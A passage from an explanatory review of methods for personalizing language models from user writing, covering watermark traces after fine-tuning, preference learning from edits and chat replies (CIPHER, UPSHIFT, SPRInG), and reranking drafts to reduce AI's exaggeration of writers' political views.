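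In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues tested whether a watermark leaves a trace in a model trained on watermarked text. They fine-tuned Llama-1 on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, some of which a watermarked Llama-2 had written. They then ran other watermarked text through the trained model and counted how often it predicted green tokens. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

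Further training on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. When 10% of the data was watermarked, the probability of a chance result rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Training a small adapter instead of the full model also weakened the trace. When all the training data was watermarked, the probability of a chance result was about 10⁻¹¹ with the adapter, compared with 10⁻³² with the full model.

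This test could be used to audit a personal model but not to filter its training data, because it shows that assistant text influenced the model but not which emails were responsible. It may also lack enough data. Sixty 150-token drafts a month add up to 108,000 tokens a year, less than 1% of the training set in the experiment.

A personal model and the assistant that drafts the emails often share a base model, which further complicates the test. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a model whose language resembles the generator's will predict green tokens unusually often even if it never trained on watermarked text. A fair test would need a comparison adapter, trained on the same base with only text the user wrote without the assistant.

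Training can also weaken a watermark built into a model's weights. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, an older method detected only 17% to 19% of texts. A new method still detected 60% to 66%, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Personalizing an open model by fine-tuning it could therefore make its later drafts harder to recognize.

The trace might slightly change a user's style. According to *Leave No TRACE* (2025), it is concentrated where several next words are about equally plausible. The choice between "thanks" and "many thanks" is one such case. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that watermarks in a model's reasoning didn't significantly change the test performance of other models trained on that reasoning, but those tests wouldn't reveal a small shift in style.

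### What an edit shows and a missing edit doesn't

An edit is clearer evidence of a user's preferences than an accepted draft, because it takes effort and shows two versions of the same message. The assistant learns what the user wanted to change and in which direction.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a system that infers written preferences from a user's edits. After each edit, a language model describes a preference that would explain it, such as "informal, short, no closing", and CIPHER stores the description with the request. For a new request, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, combines the preferences stored with them and adds the result to the prompt.

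Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate a user in 200 rounds of each task, with different preferences for different kinds of text, and counted the tokens it inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Assistant | Edits to emails | Edits to summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 31,103 | 48,269 |
| One general preference, updated every round | 26,852 | 57,915 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 8,391 | 32,974 |
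| Given the true preferences | 1,851 | 6,573 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 73% for emails and 32% for summaries. Using a single preference for all summaries did worse than no learning, which is a reason to keep separate profiles for a user's emails to suppliers and to friends. CIPHER needs up to three extra model calls per draft. Compared with no learning, its best versions used about a third more tokens for emails and twice as many for summaries.

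If a draft comes back with few or no edits, CIPHER stores its guess about the user's preference as correct. That was reasonable in the experiment because the simulated user edited whenever GPT-4 judged that a draft missed the preference. Real people edit less consistently. The writers Röttger and colleagues studied left most drafts unedited, even though they objected to many of AI's distortions.

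Suppose the project manager prefers short refusals but has time to shorten only 40% of the long drafts. Someone who prefers long refusals would shorten 2%. The table shows what two assistants would infer from four shortened drafts and six unedited ones if both start with even odds between the two preferences. The first accounts for how often the manager is in a hurry, and the second assumes that anyone who prefers short refusals would shorten 95% of long drafts.

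| Assumed editing rate | Odds from one shortened draft | Odds from one unedited draft | Odds from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 to 1 for short | 1.6 to 1 for long | About 8,400 to 1 for short |
| 95% | 47.5 to 1 for short | 19.6 to 1 for long | 11 to 1 for long |

The second assistant gets the preference wrong despite four clear corrections. Ignoring unedited drafts can also mislead it. A person who likes long refusals might shorten two out of 100 for unrelated reasons, and those two edits alone would give odds of 400 to 1 that the person prefers short ones. The assistant needs to estimate how often this user sends an unwanted draft unedited, which it could do by occasionally asking about a draft the user didn't edit.

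### Learning from replies

In a chat, people often ask for a change instead of making it themselves. For each token in the assistant's last answer, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues compares the token's probability before and after the model reads the user's reply. If the user writes "make it more formal", the probability of "Hey" might fall from 20% to 2%. Training then makes "Hey" less likely in similar answers, in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

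Training Qwen3-4B with this method raised its score from 37.9% to 46.1%, whereas training it on the chatbot's replies from the same real conversations had halved the score. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalization with simulated users. When the user wanted concise, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned.

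Unrelated replies, such as a sudden arithmetic question, had almost no effect. But the effect was occasionally slightly positive, so over many rounds training could slightly reinforce responses that users had merely moved on from. This method gets less information from an email than from a chat, because a user who sends a draft usually doesn't tell the assistant what was wrong with it. Each update also changes the model's weights, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model toward unsafe behavior this way.

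*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a user's requests for changes to adjust a language model's answers without training the model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. UPSHIFT subtracts the list for the first answer in a conversation from the list for a revised one, averages the differences over many conversations, and adds a small multiple of the average to the model's lists when it answers a new question. Averaging should partly cancel changes specific to one conversation, leaving what the user asks for repeatedly.

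Wang and colleagues had 40 simulated users each hold 60 conversations with each of two models. Another model judged answers on new topics from each user's point of view, and the researchers converted these judgments to Elo ratings. The best setting raised the smaller model's rating from 1364 to 1605 and the larger one's from 1342 to 1592. A gap of that size corresponds to winning roughly 80% of comparisons.

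Much of this gain may not be personal. In a test with five users, a user's own direction beat directions taken from other users by only 32 to 105 points, which means it won about 55% to 65% of comparisons. Most people may ask for similar improvements, and UPSHIFT would then make their assistants both better and more alike. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, and a new model may require new directions. UPSHIFT is meant to adapt how an assistant answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could preserve a user's writing style.

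### Training only on what looks new

SPRInG, Kim and Kim's system, is meant to follow real changes in a user while ignoring noise. For each new text, it calculates the average log-probability per token under the base model, *B*, and under the current personal model, *A*. The score is

(*B* − *A*) + α*B*

where α is normally 1. The first part is high when the personal model predicts the text poorly compared with the base model, which Kim and Kim interpret as novelty. The second is meant to exclude gibberish. SPRInG trains the adapter on the top 30% of texts and keeps those that remain hard to predict for retrieval.

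Adapters trained on this selection scored 0.324 on researchers' abstracts, compared with 0.312 for a random 30% of the texts and 0.300 for all of them. For reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.313, 0.312 and 0.309. Selection also reduces the compute needed for training, though SPRInG's retrieval step needs a second pass through the model for each word.

Kim and Kim didn't test the system on text that an assistant had drafted. Their formula suggests that the system would do badly on it, because a base model assigns high probability to generic text. The log-probabilities below are invented.

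| Email | Base model, *B* | Personal model, *A* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, usual style | −2.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Unaided, new style | −3.0 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Draft by the personal model, accepted | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Draft by a generic assistant, accepted | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Both accepted drafts rank above the user's real change. Setting α to 0 would move the personal model's draft below the new style, but the generic draft would still rank first.

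No choice of α can solve the underlying problem, because the score depends only on the request, the text and the two models. An email gets the same score whether the user typed it or accepted it. In one of Kim and Kim's tests, another person's texts replaced a user's for two periods, and SPRInG predicted the replacements almost as well as the user's own (0.350 and 0.352, compared with 0.355 and 0.359). They present this as robustness to sudden changes in preference, but it also means that the system learns from whoever wrote the text.

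The evidence that novelty matters is weak as well. Ranking texts only by their likelihood under the base model gave nearly the same results as using the full score. A developer could apply the score only to text that a source record marks as written without the assistant's help. This would keep out the assistant's drafts but not any habits the user had already picked up from them.

### Choosing less distorted drafts

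Röttger and colleagues tried to correct AI drafts before users saw them, because AI tends to make writers' political opinions seem more extreme. In their experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced this effect only from 7.4 to 6.2 points out of 100, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Reranking worked better, reducing the distortion by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. The researchers used readers' ratings from the main study to train two models. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The assistant then wrote several paragraphs, and the program chose the one with the smallest gap between the two predictions.

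With reranking, the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Reranking also reduced AI's effects on perceived clarity, which writers had welcomed, and on perceived confidence by about 27% each, because readers tend to see extreme writers as clearer and more confident.

This remedy has the advantage of having been tested on real co-written text, but the test covered only one kind of distortion in a single round, with no retraining. The remedy also requires several drafts for every request and a large set of reader ratings, which would be harder to collect for private emails than for political opinions.

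The lower acceptance rate may even help with retraining. If people sent the AI paragraph only when they preferred it, the average distortion entering their files would fall by 62%, from about 4.4 points per message (0.589 × 7.4) to 1.7 (0.488 × 3.4), and more of the messages would be in their own words. But developers who want people to use their drafts have an incentive to keep acceptance high, and Röttger and colleagues expect little investment in less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way to reduce distortion without lowering acceptance.
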